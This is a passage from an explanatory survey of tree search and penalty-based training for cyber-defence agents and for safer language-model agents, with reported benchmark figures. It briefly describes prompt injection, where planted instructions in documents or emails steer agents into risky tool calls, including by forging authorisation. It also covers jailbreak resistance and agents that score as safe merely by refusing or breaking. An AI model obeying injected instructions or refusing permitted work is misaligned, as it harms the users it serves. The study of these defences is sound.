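| Original, plus 1 for each step without a penalty | −15.85 | −17.21 |

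Dividing every penalty by ten can't change which policy is best, because every policy's total shrinks by the same factor. Agents trained with the smaller penalties still did much worse against Meander, so the problem was in how they learned. Bates and colleagues suspect that such small, infrequent penalties give too weak a signal. Larger penalties sped up early learning against B-line but didn't improve the final score.

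The uneven penalties also change what the agent should do. The penalty for restoring a user machine now equals the penalty for 100 steps of attacker control, the length of a whole run. This may explain the poor score against Meander, which takes over every user machine it can before moving on.

A small bonus for quiet steps slightly improved the score against B-line, but the improvement was not statistically significant. The bonus did not lead the agents to avoid scanning machines that might be compromised, which was one way they could have exploited it.

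In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) later trained some agents without penalties. These agents earned 1 point for each step in which no machine was compromised and the attacker was still in the user subnet, and nothing otherwise. Against B-line in CAGE-2, they averaged 1.29 compromised machines per step, compared with 1.41 for agents trained on the standard penalties. They also restored machines less often, even though restoring carried no penalty.

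The paper recommends such sparse rewards partly because they lead to lower-risk policies. That held in a simpler simulation called Yawning Titan, but not in CAGE-2. In the worst 5% of CAGE-2 runs, agents with the sparse reward had 3.11 compromised machines per step, while those with the standard penalties had 2.02. The attacker also disrupted the operational server 0.28 times per run against the sparse-reward agents and 0.03 times against the others, which were penalised heavily for an outage.

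### C-POMCP: searching before every action

These agents react to each observation without looking ahead. Hammar and colleagues developed C-POMCP (causal partially observable Monte Carlo planning), a planner that searches before each action. In its model, each machine is unknown to the attacker, known, scanned, compromised or under the attacker's full control. The defender can't see a machine's state, only network activity, which both the attacker and ordinary users affect.

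The planner therefore begins each decision by estimating the hidden states. It keeps 1,000 "particles", each a complete guess about the network and the attacker's strategy. After every step it moves each particle forward in a simulator, then draws a new set, favouring particles that make the latest observation most likely. Suppose a server is compromised in 300 of the particles, and an alert appears that has a probability of 0.8 if the server is compromised and 0.2 if it isn't. Those 300 particles get a total weight of 300 × 0.8 = 240 and the other 700 get 700 × 0.2 = 140, so the server is compromised in about 63% of the new particles.

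Next, the planner uses a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which others, to remove actions that can't improve the outcome. Analysing a machine just before the run ends, for instance, produces information too late to use. In CAGE-2, the planner never starts a decoy that is already running. It also doesn't restore machines it believes are clean or remove malware from them, and it doesn't analyse machines it believes are compromised or place decoys on them. This pruning made the search tree 90% to 95% smaller.

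Unlike a shield, which removes dangerous actions, this pruning removes actions that look useless. It depends on the particles, so if they wrongly represent a server as clean, it removes the option of restoring that server. Hammar and colleagues prove that exact pruning is at least as hard as solving the whole planning problem, so C-POMCP uses an approximation.

Finally, the planner runs a UCT search over the remaining actions. Each simulation starts from a randomly drawn particle, so the search tests an action against many possible states of the attack. The simulation continues from a new node for four steps in which the defender does nothing. When time runs out, the planner takes the action with the highest average reward.

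Hammar and colleagues prove that the chosen action converges in probability to the best one as the number of particles and the search time grow without limit. The theorem assumes a finite number of steps, exact pruning and a large enough exploration bonus. It gives no estimate of how close the planner gets in 15 seconds. The best action is the one with the highest average reward under the fixed penalties, so the theorem also doesn't bound the chance of an outage.

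### Results against CARDIFF-PPO and plain search

Hammar and colleagues compared C-POMCP with CARDIFF-PPO, the competition winner that Bates and colleagues had retrained, and with POMCP, the same search without the causal pruning. These are the scores over 100 steps, with 15 seconds of search per decision for the two planners:

| Attacker | CARDIFF-PPO | C-POMCP | POMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | −13.69 | −12.98 | −30.88 |
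| Meander | −17.16 | −15.87 | −45.19 |
| Either, chosen at random | −15.28 | −14.43 | −38.04 |

The pruning mattered more than the amount of search. Against B-line, C-POMCP scored −25.05 with 0.05 seconds per decision, while POMCP scored −29.51 with 30 seconds.

C-POMCP's lead over CARDIFF-PPO is much less certain. The averages come from three random seeds, and Hammar and colleagues say that not all the differences are statistically significant. When Bates and colleagues retrained the CARDIFF-PPO design on the same version of CAGE-2, it scored −15.99 against B-line instead of −13.69. That difference is about three times C-POMCP's lead.

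CARDIFF-PPO fell to −429 when the researchers randomised the layout of the user and enterprise subnets. C-POMCP scored −13.32 and POMCP −29.51. Both planners' scores and standard deviations are identical to those for the fixed layout, so they may not be separate measurements. A planner that searches with an up-to-date simulator should still cope better with a new layout than a policy trained on the old one.

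C-POMCP also needs no training, while CARDIFF-PPO trained for 2,000 minutes. Hammar and colleagues report that C-POMCP needs two orders of magnitude less computing time. This advantage shrinks with use, because CARDIFF-PPO, once trained, decides in a ten-thousandth of a second. At 15 seconds per decision, C-POMCP takes 25 minutes for a 100-step run, so 80 runs take as long as CARDIFF-PPO's training. Search is therefore most attractive for a network that changes often enough to make a trained policy obsolete.

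### ACDZero: searching only during training

*ACDZero* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a system for CAGE-4, keeps the fast decisions of a trained policy. The agent represents its part of the computer network as a graph with nodes for machines, subnets, ports and files. A graph neural network combines information along the links, so its output doesn't depend on the order the machines are listed in. This helps because the computer network's layout changes in every run.

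Like MuZero, ACDZero learns its own model and searches inside it. It runs 16 simulations per decision and trains the policy to match how often the search chose each action. PPO updates the same policy from the actual rewards, and training also improves the model's predictions of rewards and values. After training, the agent uses the policy alone.

A subnet has at least five machines and the defender has four possible actions on each, so sixteen simulations are too few to try every action even once. The search therefore relies heavily on the probabilities that the policy already assigns.

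Li and colleagues tested the agents over 100 runs against CAGE-4's standard scripted attacker:

| Agent | Mean reward | Disruptions per run | Machines kept clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | −606.20 | 9.84 | 19% |
| PPO | −597.28 | 9.51 | 21% |
| Graph baseline | −193.68 | 2.45 | 74% |
| ACDZero | −150.03 | 1.28 | 82% |

The ACDZero paper reports a 29.2% improvement over the graph baseline, which is roughly the gap between the two scores divided by ACDZero's own score. Dividing by the baseline's score instead gives 22.5%. The baseline ranked fifth on the challenge's leaderboard, so beating it doesn't make ACDZero the best defender. A hierarchical agent called H-MARL Expert has a published score of −129.53.

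ACDZero reached its final performance after about 30,000 training episodes, compared with 40,000 for the baseline. But each of its training steps took 2.5 times as much computation, so by these figures it used nearly twice as much in total.

Li and colleagues also removed one component at a time. The score fell to −175.23 without training the policy on the search results, to −162.45 without the random noise that varies the search's first action, and to −158.91 with a fixed exploration constant. Without the search it fell to −193.68, with a standard deviation of 21.07. Both numbers match the graph baseline's, so this result may be the baseline repeated. If it is, the comparison measures the combined effect of the search and every other difference between the two systems.

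### What a CAGE-4 score contains

The graph baseline's score is the published result of the KEEP agent, which Rice and colleagues audited. KEEP restored machines about 77 times per run, and the one-point penalty for each restore made up 41% of its total loss. H-MARL Expert restored about 37 times, and that difference accounts for 40 of the 51 points between the two agents in the audit. ACDZero's results don't include a count of restores, so there is no way to tell how much of its lead came from stopping the attacker and how much from restoring less often.

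Chance also affects the scores. KEEP chooses its actions partly at random, and Rice and colleagues estimate that an average over 100 runs has a standard error of about 6 points, which is too small to explain ACDZero's 44-point lead. Retraining changes the scores more. Three copies of KEEP that the researchers trained from scratch with different random seeds scored between −190 and −317, so a comparison between two trained agents may not hold for their methods in general.

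Removing the randomness, so that KEEP always took its most likely action, lowered its score from −187 to −552. A designer therefore can't assume that an agent trained with some randomness is safer without it.

### Attackers outside the script

All the scores so far come from attackers that follow fixed scripts. Rice and colleagues wrote a harsher script for CAGE-4, called "Wrecker". It has the same actions as the standard attacker but gains full control of machines faster, keeps returning to machines it controls, and spends more of its time there causing damage instead of exploring. Against Wrecker, KEEP's score fell from −187 to −1,116 and H-MARL Expert's from −136 to −843. This modest change of tactics increased losses about sixfold, even though Wrecker doesn't learn or adapt.

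Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026) went on to train attackers against particular defenders in *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*. They used CAGE-2 and gave some attackers two new abilities. These attackers could flood a machine with traffic, or use a stealthy exploit that the defender's monitoring detects 10% of the time, compared with 95% for the ordinary exploit.

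CAGE-2's own reward gives an attacker little guidance during a long attack. The researchers therefore rewarded progress through a behaviour tree, a structured plan whose stages are to flood several machines, break into the enterprise subnet, reach the operational server and keep disrupting it. They measured success as the share of steps in which the attacker disrupted that server:

| Defender | Scripted attackers | Learned attacker, original actions | Learned attacker, both new actions |
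|---|---|---|---|
| Competition winner | 0% | 66% | 67% |
| KEEP | 0% | 0% | 63% |

The competition winner was already vulnerable without the new actions, but its perfect record against the scripts did not show this. The results also depended on how the attacker was trained. Attackers that had both new actions but learned only from CAGE-2's own reward succeeded in 24% of steps against the competition winner and 15% against KEEP. A defender can therefore look robust because the attacker was poorly trained.

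Potteiger and colleagues then retrained KEEP on a mixture of learned and scripted attackers. The success rate of the attacker with both new actions fell from 63% to zero, and KEEP's score against it rose from −894 to −40. KEEP's scores against the other two attackers worsened only slightly, from −14.9 to −21.2 against B-line and from −16.8 to −18.8 against Meander.

The learned attackers in this test were the ones KEEP had just trained against. The researchers didn't train a new attacker against the retrained defender, a test that the defended Go programs failed. They also didn't include a defender that plans with tree search. C-POMCP might adapt better than a fixed policy, but its particles contain only the attacker strategies in its simulator, so a new kind of attack could cause errors in both its belief and its pruning.

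### Checking the defender's actions

C-POMCP and ACDZero both maximise a penalised reward without a separate limit on outages or interruptions. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates and colleagues suggest training network defenders under a CVaR limit, but leave this to future work.

KEEP and H-MARL Expert each have a rule that stops an agent from issuing a new order while it is still carrying out the last one. The simulator discards such orders but still deducts points for any restores among them. In the audit of CAGE-4, turning the rule off lowered H-MARL Expert's score by 146 points per run. Exactly the same actions took place on the network, and the whole loss came from deductions for discarded restores.

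The rule also affected learning. Rice and colleagues trained four pairs of KEEP agents, with the rule on for one agent in each pair and off for the other. The agents trained without it were ahead after 100 training updates but behind from 200 onwards in all four pairs. Even when both agents used the rule during testing, the average scores after 400 updates were −458 for those trained with it and −708 for those trained without it.

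The other check was a supervisor that overrides the policy. It orders a restore when an intruder is on a machine, with orders to the same agent at least 32 steps apart. Against Wrecker, it recovered 67% of the extra loss for KEEP and 59% for H-MARL Expert when it waited until the agent was free. When it gave orders immediately, the simulator discarded many of them, and the figures fell to 49% and 14%. Against the standard attacker, the supervisor brought no clear improvement. It also had exact information about which machines the attacker had entered, which a real defender has to infer from alerts.

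### From simulators to real networks

Rice and colleagues know of no defender in live use whose response policy was trained with reinforcement learning. Automated responses on real networks follow fixed playbooks that isolate or reinstall a machine when a known sign of attack appears. The evidence for learned defenders comes almost entirely from simulators and small test networks, because nobody can train an agent against live intrusions on a working network.

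CybORG, the software behind the CAGE challenges, includes an emulator that runs on Amazon's cloud service. According to Bates and colleagues, CybORG's developers used the emulator to check that actions have the same effects in the emulator as in the simulation. This makes the simulated actions more credible, but it doesn't test how real attackers or users would respond.

Recorded data from a live network can't fully replace a simulator. Hammar and colleagues prove that a defender in CAGE-2 can't work out the effects of its actions from its observations alone, because two networks can produce identical observations but respond differently to the same action. The defender needs either an accurate model of the network or controlled experiments on it, and experiments on a working network can interrupt service.

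## Applying penalties and tree search to language-model agents

Researchers have adapted penalties and tree search to language models, where the actions are reasoning steps or tool calls, which are requests to other programs, such as a search engine or an email account. A network simulator deducts points for harm by a fixed rule, but no fixed rule can determine whether a model's answer about medicines is dangerous or whether forwarding an email will hurt someone.

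### Sentences and tool calls as actions

In a search over reasoning steps, the state is the text so far and each action appends a step, so the program can compute the next state without a world model. The results of tool calls are harder to predict because they depend on files, websites and people, and no exact simulator covers all of these.

Language-model agents also have far too many possible actions for ordinary UCT, which tries every action at a node at least once. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings of 20 pieces. The search therefore samples a few candidate steps from the model at each node, so it can't find a safe step that the model never generates.

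Another model usually has to score the danger, because no sensor can detect harm in text the way it can detect a collision. That model often scores helpfulness too, since designers want answers that are both helpful and harmless. These aims conflict, because a model that refuses every request is harmless but doesn't help the user.

### STAIR: searching over reasoning steps

*STAIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used tree search to generate training data for safer models. It first trained a model to write out its reasoning in marked steps before its final answer. The data for this first stage consisted of 20,000 prompts, half about safety and half about general helpfulness, with example answers that GPT-4o had rewritten in this format.

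Each node of the search tree holds one reasoning step. The search selects a node, samples several possible next steps from the model and continues until it reaches a final answer. The model then rates its own answer for helpfulness, H, and safety, S, both between −1 and 1, where a positive S means the answer is safe. The search combines the ratings into a reward,

R = S × H + 2S

and passes it back to every step on the path.

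Zhang and colleagues required this reward to have three properties:

- Every safe answer scores higher than every unsafe one.
- Greater helpfulness raises the score of a safe answer and lowers that of an unsafe one, because clearer harmful instructions do more damage.
- If either rating stays fixed at a suitable value, differences in the reward equal differences in the other rating. On harmless questions, the search then works as it would for helpfulness alone.

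Writing the reward as S(H + 2) makes these easy to check. H + 2 is between 1 and 3, so the reward has the same sign as S, and a higher H moves it further from zero. At S = 1 the reward is H + 2, and at H = −1 it is S.

Zhang and colleagues also derived a general formula. If the effect of H on the reward depends only on S, through a function F(S), the last two properties require

R = F(S) × H + S − C₂F(S) + c

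where C₂ is the value of H at which the reward tracks safety alone, and c is a constant. F must have the same sign as S and equal 1 at the value of S where the reward tracks helpfulness alone. They chose F(S) = S, C₂ = −1 and c = 0, which gives the formula above.

Suppose a user asks for harmful instructions. A refusal with S = 0.9 and H = −0.5 earns 1.35. A vague harmful answer with S = −0.9 and H = −0.5 earns −1.35, and a detailed one with the same S and H = 0.9 earns −2.61.

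An ordinary penalty with a fixed weight can't guarantee this order. With a reward of H + λS, a very helpful answer that is barely unsafe (H = 1, S = −0.01) beats an unhelpful one that is barely safe (H = −1, S = 0.01) whenever λ is below 100. Safety ratings closer to zero require an even higher λ.

However, the order holds only for final answers. Suppose one reasoning step always leads to a flat refusal worth 0.5. Another leads to an excellent answer worth 3 in 80% of simulations and a harmful one worth −3 in the other 20%. The second step averages 1.8, so a search that averages its results selects it. CVaR and other measures of the worst outcomes are meant to fix this weakness.

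### Training on preferences from the tree

After the search, the program pairs steps that follow the same earlier reasoning but have different values. It keeps a pair only if the gap is wide enough and the better step's value is high enough. The model then learns from these pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which reduces

−log σ(β log(p₁/q₁) − β log(p₂/q₂))

for each pair. Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the new model gives the better and worse steps, and q₁ and q₂ are those from the model before this round of training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the new model can drift from the old one. Training makes the better step more likely relative to the worse one.

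Zhang and colleagues repeated the search and training three times, with about 10,000 prompts per round. The last two rounds also included jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. StrongReject measures resistance to jailbreaks on a scale from 0 to 1, AlpacaEval gives the share of answers that a judge preferred to GPT-4's, and GSM8k is a set of maths problems.

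| Version of the model | StrongReject | AlpacaEval | GSM8k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.41 | 25.6% | 85.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.47 | 9.2% | 72.0% |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.51 | 15.3% | 84.2% |
| SACPO, which trains for the two aims in turn | 0.73 | 20.4% | 86.5% |
| STAIR before any search | 0.65 | 31.2% | 86.1% |
| STAIR after one round | 0.70 | 34.5% | 86.8% |
| STAIR after two rounds | 0.80 | 36.2% | 87.3% |
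| STAIR after three rounds | 0.88 | 38.7% | 87.6% |

The other methods made the model safer but less helpful, while STAIR improved both. However, learning to reason in steps, which happens before the search, accounts for 52% of the total gain on StrongReject, and for 76% with a second model, Qwen2-7B.

The tree can also help after training. Zhang and colleagues used its values to train a separate model that scores partial answers. When the program kept only the highest-scoring partial answers at each step, Llama's StrongReject score rose from 0.88 to 0.94.

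### PRISM: leaving the safety score where it is

STAIR's backup can lower the value of a sound reasoning step because of a later mistake. *PRISM* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) avoids this in models that handle both images and text. Its model examines the request, describes the image, considers the two together and then answers. Sometimes the request and the image each look harmless but are dangerous together, so an accurate description of the image shouldn't lose value if the final answer is harmful.

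PRISM uses GPT-4o to rate the safety of each step, and rates helpfulness by comparing steps with reference answers. It passes only the helpfulness ratings back up the tree.

This avoids penalizing good early steps unfairly, but it removes look-ahead from the safety rating. A step that looks harmless keeps its good rating even if it makes a harmful answer likely.

With Qwen2-VL as the base model, PRISM reduced the success rate of jailbreaks to 1.46% on one test and 0.05% on another. It scored 48.9 on a test of general ability, while three other defences scored 46.8, 17.7 and 12.9. Li and colleagues used different models and tests from STAIR's, so the results don't show which way of handling safety scores works better.

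### COMPASS: searching for failures to correct

*COMPASS* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses tree search to find an agent's failures so that training can correct them. The agents look up documents before answering, which makes them more accurate but also more likely to give harmful answers that the underlying model would have refused to give.

Playing out every simulated run would take a lot of computation, so another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, estimates the value of each partial run. When a run ends in harm, the program finds the first risky step, and the base model writes a safer alternative. The base model also writes safer alternatives to later risky steps and to the final answer. The agent then trains by DPO on pairs of the original and safer versions. The training data came from 8,000 ordinary questions and 2,000 safety prompts.

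In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2026) trained similar agents by reinforcement learning without tree search. They had found that letting Qwen2.5-7B look things up raised its rate of harmful answers from 16.2% to 29.1% on one set of harmful prompts. Training it only for accuracy raised the rate to 32.4%.

Their reward is negative for any unsafe answer and between 1 and 4 for a safe one, depending on how helpful it is. Like STAIR's reward, it ranks every safe answer above every unsafe one, but it gives all unsafe answers the same score. The agent also gets a bonus for each safe search query and a penalty for each unsafe one. Only a set number of queries count, which limits what the agent can gain from needless searches. The method reduced harmful answers by about 70% on average, and the agent was about as accurate as one trained for accuracy alone.

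Shen and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives averages over three sets of harmful prompts and three sets of factual questions. Search-R1 is an agent trained only for accuracy.

| Agent | Training examples | Harmful answers (Qwen / Llama) | Correct answers (Qwen / Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained agent | None | 52.1% / 27.3% | 28.4% / 30.1% |
| Search-R1 | 79,000 | 57.8% / 43.9% | 34.1% / 31.1% |
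| SafeSearch | 91,000 | 20.0% / 24.8% | 33.1% / 31.2% |
| COMPASS | 10,000 | 18.0% / 14.6% | 35.3% / 34.1% |

COMPASS did better than SafeSearch while using about a ninth as many training examples. On the jailbreak set, however, it still gave harmful answers to 23% of prompts with Qwen and 30% with Llama.

### RUBAS: rewards from a checklist

Agents that use many kinds of tools can also become safer without tree search. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) checks each training run against a list of yes-or-no criteria. These cover which tools the agent used, what inputs it gave them, whether its response was safe and whether it helped the user. GPT-5.1 wrote the criteria for each task. Ordinary code checks nearly all of them, and a model judges only refusals. The reward is a weighted average of the results.

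With Qwen3-8B, RUBAS reduced the average risk score on four safety benchmarks from 52.7% to 15.9%, while accuracy on a tool-use test fell from 83.7% to 79.5%. With Qwen3-14B, risk fell from 54.8% to 24.8% and accuracy from 85.3% to 82.5%.

When Loye and colleagues left out the criteria for safe responses, the safety score fell by 12 points with almost no change in tool-use accuracy. Leaving out the criteria for tool inputs raised the safety score by 6.2 points but lowered accuracy by 3.8.

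### Whether the tree search itself helps

These results don't show how much tree search contributes. COMPASS and SafeSearch differ in their training data, learning algorithms and judges, and in whether they use a tree. STAIR's comparisons all use data from its trees. After one round, training on pairs of steps gave a StrongReject score of 0.70, compared with 0.67 for pairs of complete answers from the same trees. This supports comparing individual steps, but a program could also collect such pairs without tree search, by sampling several next steps at random points.

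COMPASS comes closest to isolating the effect of the search. Shen and colleagues replaced its guided search with random runs, and then with a tree search that lacked DeepSeek's estimates of partial runs. With the same amount of training data, the full method made the agent safer than either alternative and cost less to run. But the comparison with random runs doesn't separate the effect of the tree from that of DeepSeek's estimates, and the comparison with the plain tree search measures only the effect of the estimates. To isolate the effect of the tree, researchers would have to compare the plain tree search with random runs that use the same amount of computing.

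### A penalty on risky tools

A designer can also make an agent safer without retraining it by limiting which tools it can see. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) describes a method called risk-aware causal gating. It gives each tool a risk of 0 if it only reads information, 1 if it makes changes that are easy to undo, and 4 if it does something like deleting a file, sending an email or transferring money. A planner then uses an ordinary path search, not MCTS, to find the sequence of tools that reaches the goal with the lowest score, which is the number of steps plus λ times the total risk.

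Suppose the agent can reach its goal in one step with a high-risk tool or in four steps with tools of zero risk. The planner switches to the safe path at

λ† = (L_safe − L_risk) / risk(HIGH) = (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75

where L_safe and L_risk are the lengths of the two paths. At λ = 0.5, the risky path scores 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 and the safe path scores 4, so the planner takes the risky one. At λ = 1, the risky path scores 5 and the planner takes the safe one. The threshold is again the gain from taking the risk divided by the amount of risk, as it was for Routes A and B.

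The method also has a gate that, like a shield, hides any tool with a risk above zero until a trusted step, such as user confirmation, authorises its use.

Iyer and Babu tested six values of λ on 182 simulated tasks. The agent completed 89% of tasks when λ was 0, 0.25 or 0.5, and all of them when λ was 1, 2 or 4. With a low λ, the planner chose shortcuts that the gate blocked, and the agent got stuck. The gate never exposed an unauthorised risky tool at any value of λ, so the penalty improved task performance but not safety in these tests.

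Iyer and Babu also tested prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in a document or email that the agent reads. With a planner that ignored risk, seven language models each made the attacker's high-risk tool call in 25% of trials. With risk-aware gating, none ever did. However, in a test where the attacker could forge the authorisation, the rate with gating rose back to 25%. These percentages depend on the benchmark, since Iyer and Babu wrote the tasks and built a risky shortcut into a quarter of those used for this test.

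### A risk budget for the whole workflow

Several tool calls can each pass a safety check and still add up to too much risk. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives the agent one risk budget for its whole workflow. Before each action, the program samples 200 possible outputs and scores the risk of each using fixed rules and a language model. It then averages roughly the worst 5%, giving more weight to the worst of these, and compares the result with the remaining budget.

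If the action's estimated risk fits within the remaining budget, the program allows the action and deducts that risk from the budget. Otherwise the agent has to try another action, and after several failed attempts the program ends the workflow with a safe standard response. For example, two actions with an estimated risk of 6 each reduce a budget of 20 to 8. An action with an estimated risk of 12 would have been allowed at the start but now exceeds the budget.

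Pan and colleagues varied the budget from 5 to 10,000. With all four language models they tested, a larger budget made the agent more useful but less safe, because more actions, both harmless and harmful, passed the check. They recommend a budget of about 20.

When another test removed the budget entirely, attacks through the user's prompt succeeded 33 to 51 percentage points more often, depending on the model. Performance on ordinary tasks rose by at most one point and fell for two of the four models. A budget of 20 therefore seems to have little effect on usefulness, and the smallest budgets probably cause most of the loss.

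With the budget in place, these attacks still succeeded in 40% to 48% of runs. The method also uses 2.3 times as much computation as an undefended agent. It estimates the risk of only the next action, so it can't detect when a low-risk action now will make a high-risk one unavoidable later.

### Removing tools before the agent can misuse them

*SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned world model to try to anticipate such problems. The system runs on the server that supplies an agent's tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to other software. When the agent requests a tool call, the system predicts the resulting state and labels it safe, critical or unsafe. A critical state is still safe, but using some tool in it could cause a disaster.

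If the predicted state is unsafe, the system blocks the call. Otherwise it allows the call but removes any tools that would be dangerous in the new state. For example, an agent that has just gained administrator access might no longer be able to switch off the firewall, but could still open the one port it needs to continue its task.

On ToolEmu, a benchmark with simulated tools, SafeMCP raised the safety score of a GPT-4o agent from 0.42 to 0.99, while its usefulness fell from 0.25 to 0.22. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, safety rose from 0.63 to 0.94 and usefulness fell from 0.54 to 0.42.

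Learning to predict the results of tool calls contributed to these gains. On another benchmark, AgentHarm, leaving out that stage of training raised the score for harmful behaviour from 0.19 to 0.26 and lowered the score on harmless tasks from 0.69 to 0.66. This is evidence for look-ahead, but not for tree search, because SafeMCP doesn't build a tree of possible futures.

### Mistakes by safety judges

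Errors in a model's judgement carry over into a search or training method that relies on it. In STAIR, an answer with H = 1 earns 0.15 if its safety rating is 0.05 and −0.15 if the rating is −0.05, so a small rating error can make an unsafe answer score higher than a safe one. Because the model rates its own answers, it may miss the same dangers when judging an answer as when writing one. As with errors in a world model, a larger search is more likely to find an answer that the judge overrates.

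Judges also affect the published results. Zhan and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B, without looking anything up, gave harmful answers to 16.2% of the 919 harmful prompts in one test. Shen and colleagues reported 24.7% for the same model on a test of the same size from the same source. The two teams used different judges, and their instructions to the model may also have differed. This 8.5-point gap is much larger than COMPASS's lead over SafeSearch with Qwen.

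Pan and colleagues tested how sensitive their method is to such errors by corrupting 10% of the risk scores at random. In their table, the attack success rate rose only from 45.2% to 45.6%, but performance on ordinary tasks fell from 63.6% to 59.4%. The paper's text gives different attack rates for the same test, 36.0% and 36.3%. Random errors are a mild test, because an attacker would look for harmful actions that the judge consistently rates as safe.

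The reported false-positive rate of 36.7% is the share of ordinary tasks the agent failed, and the reported false-negative rate of 3.9% is the success rate of attacks on the same benchmark, so neither measures the judge separately. Calculated this way, even an agent with no defence has a false-positive rate of 43%, although it never flags anything.

### Refusals that count as safety

An agent that does nothing can get an excellent safety score. In the RUBAS experiments, DPO reduced the average risk score of GLM-4.7-Flash to 6.9%, the lowest for that model, but the model's accuracy on the tool-use test was zero because training had broken it. RUBAS reduced the risk score only to 28.2%, with an accuracy of 71.0%.

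Some of STAIR's safety tests only count refusals of harmful prompts, so they can't distinguish a careful model from one that refuses too much. STAIR's rising AlpacaEval score is evidence against blanket refusal. SafeSearch and COMPASS also rate how helpful safe answers are, for example whether they suggest a legal alternative. Pandit and colleagues penalize excess harm in language-model training but keep helpfulness as the main objective.

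### From benchmarks to real use

Several of these methods had an advantage in their tests. Wang and colleagues trained SafeMCP on data that included tools from ToolEmu and AgentHarm, two of the three benchmarks they tested it on, and they note that transferring its safety training to new settings remains an open problem. Loye and colleagues trained RUBAS on synthetic tasks and warn that real users' intentions and the side effects of real tools can be less clear. They recommend combining their training with monitoring and human confirmation of high-impact actions.

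STAIR, COMPASS and RUBAS also used fairly small models, most with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Results for one model may not carry over to another. For example, RUBAS lowered the average risk score by 37 percentage points with Qwen3-8B but by only 9 with GLM-4.7-Flash.
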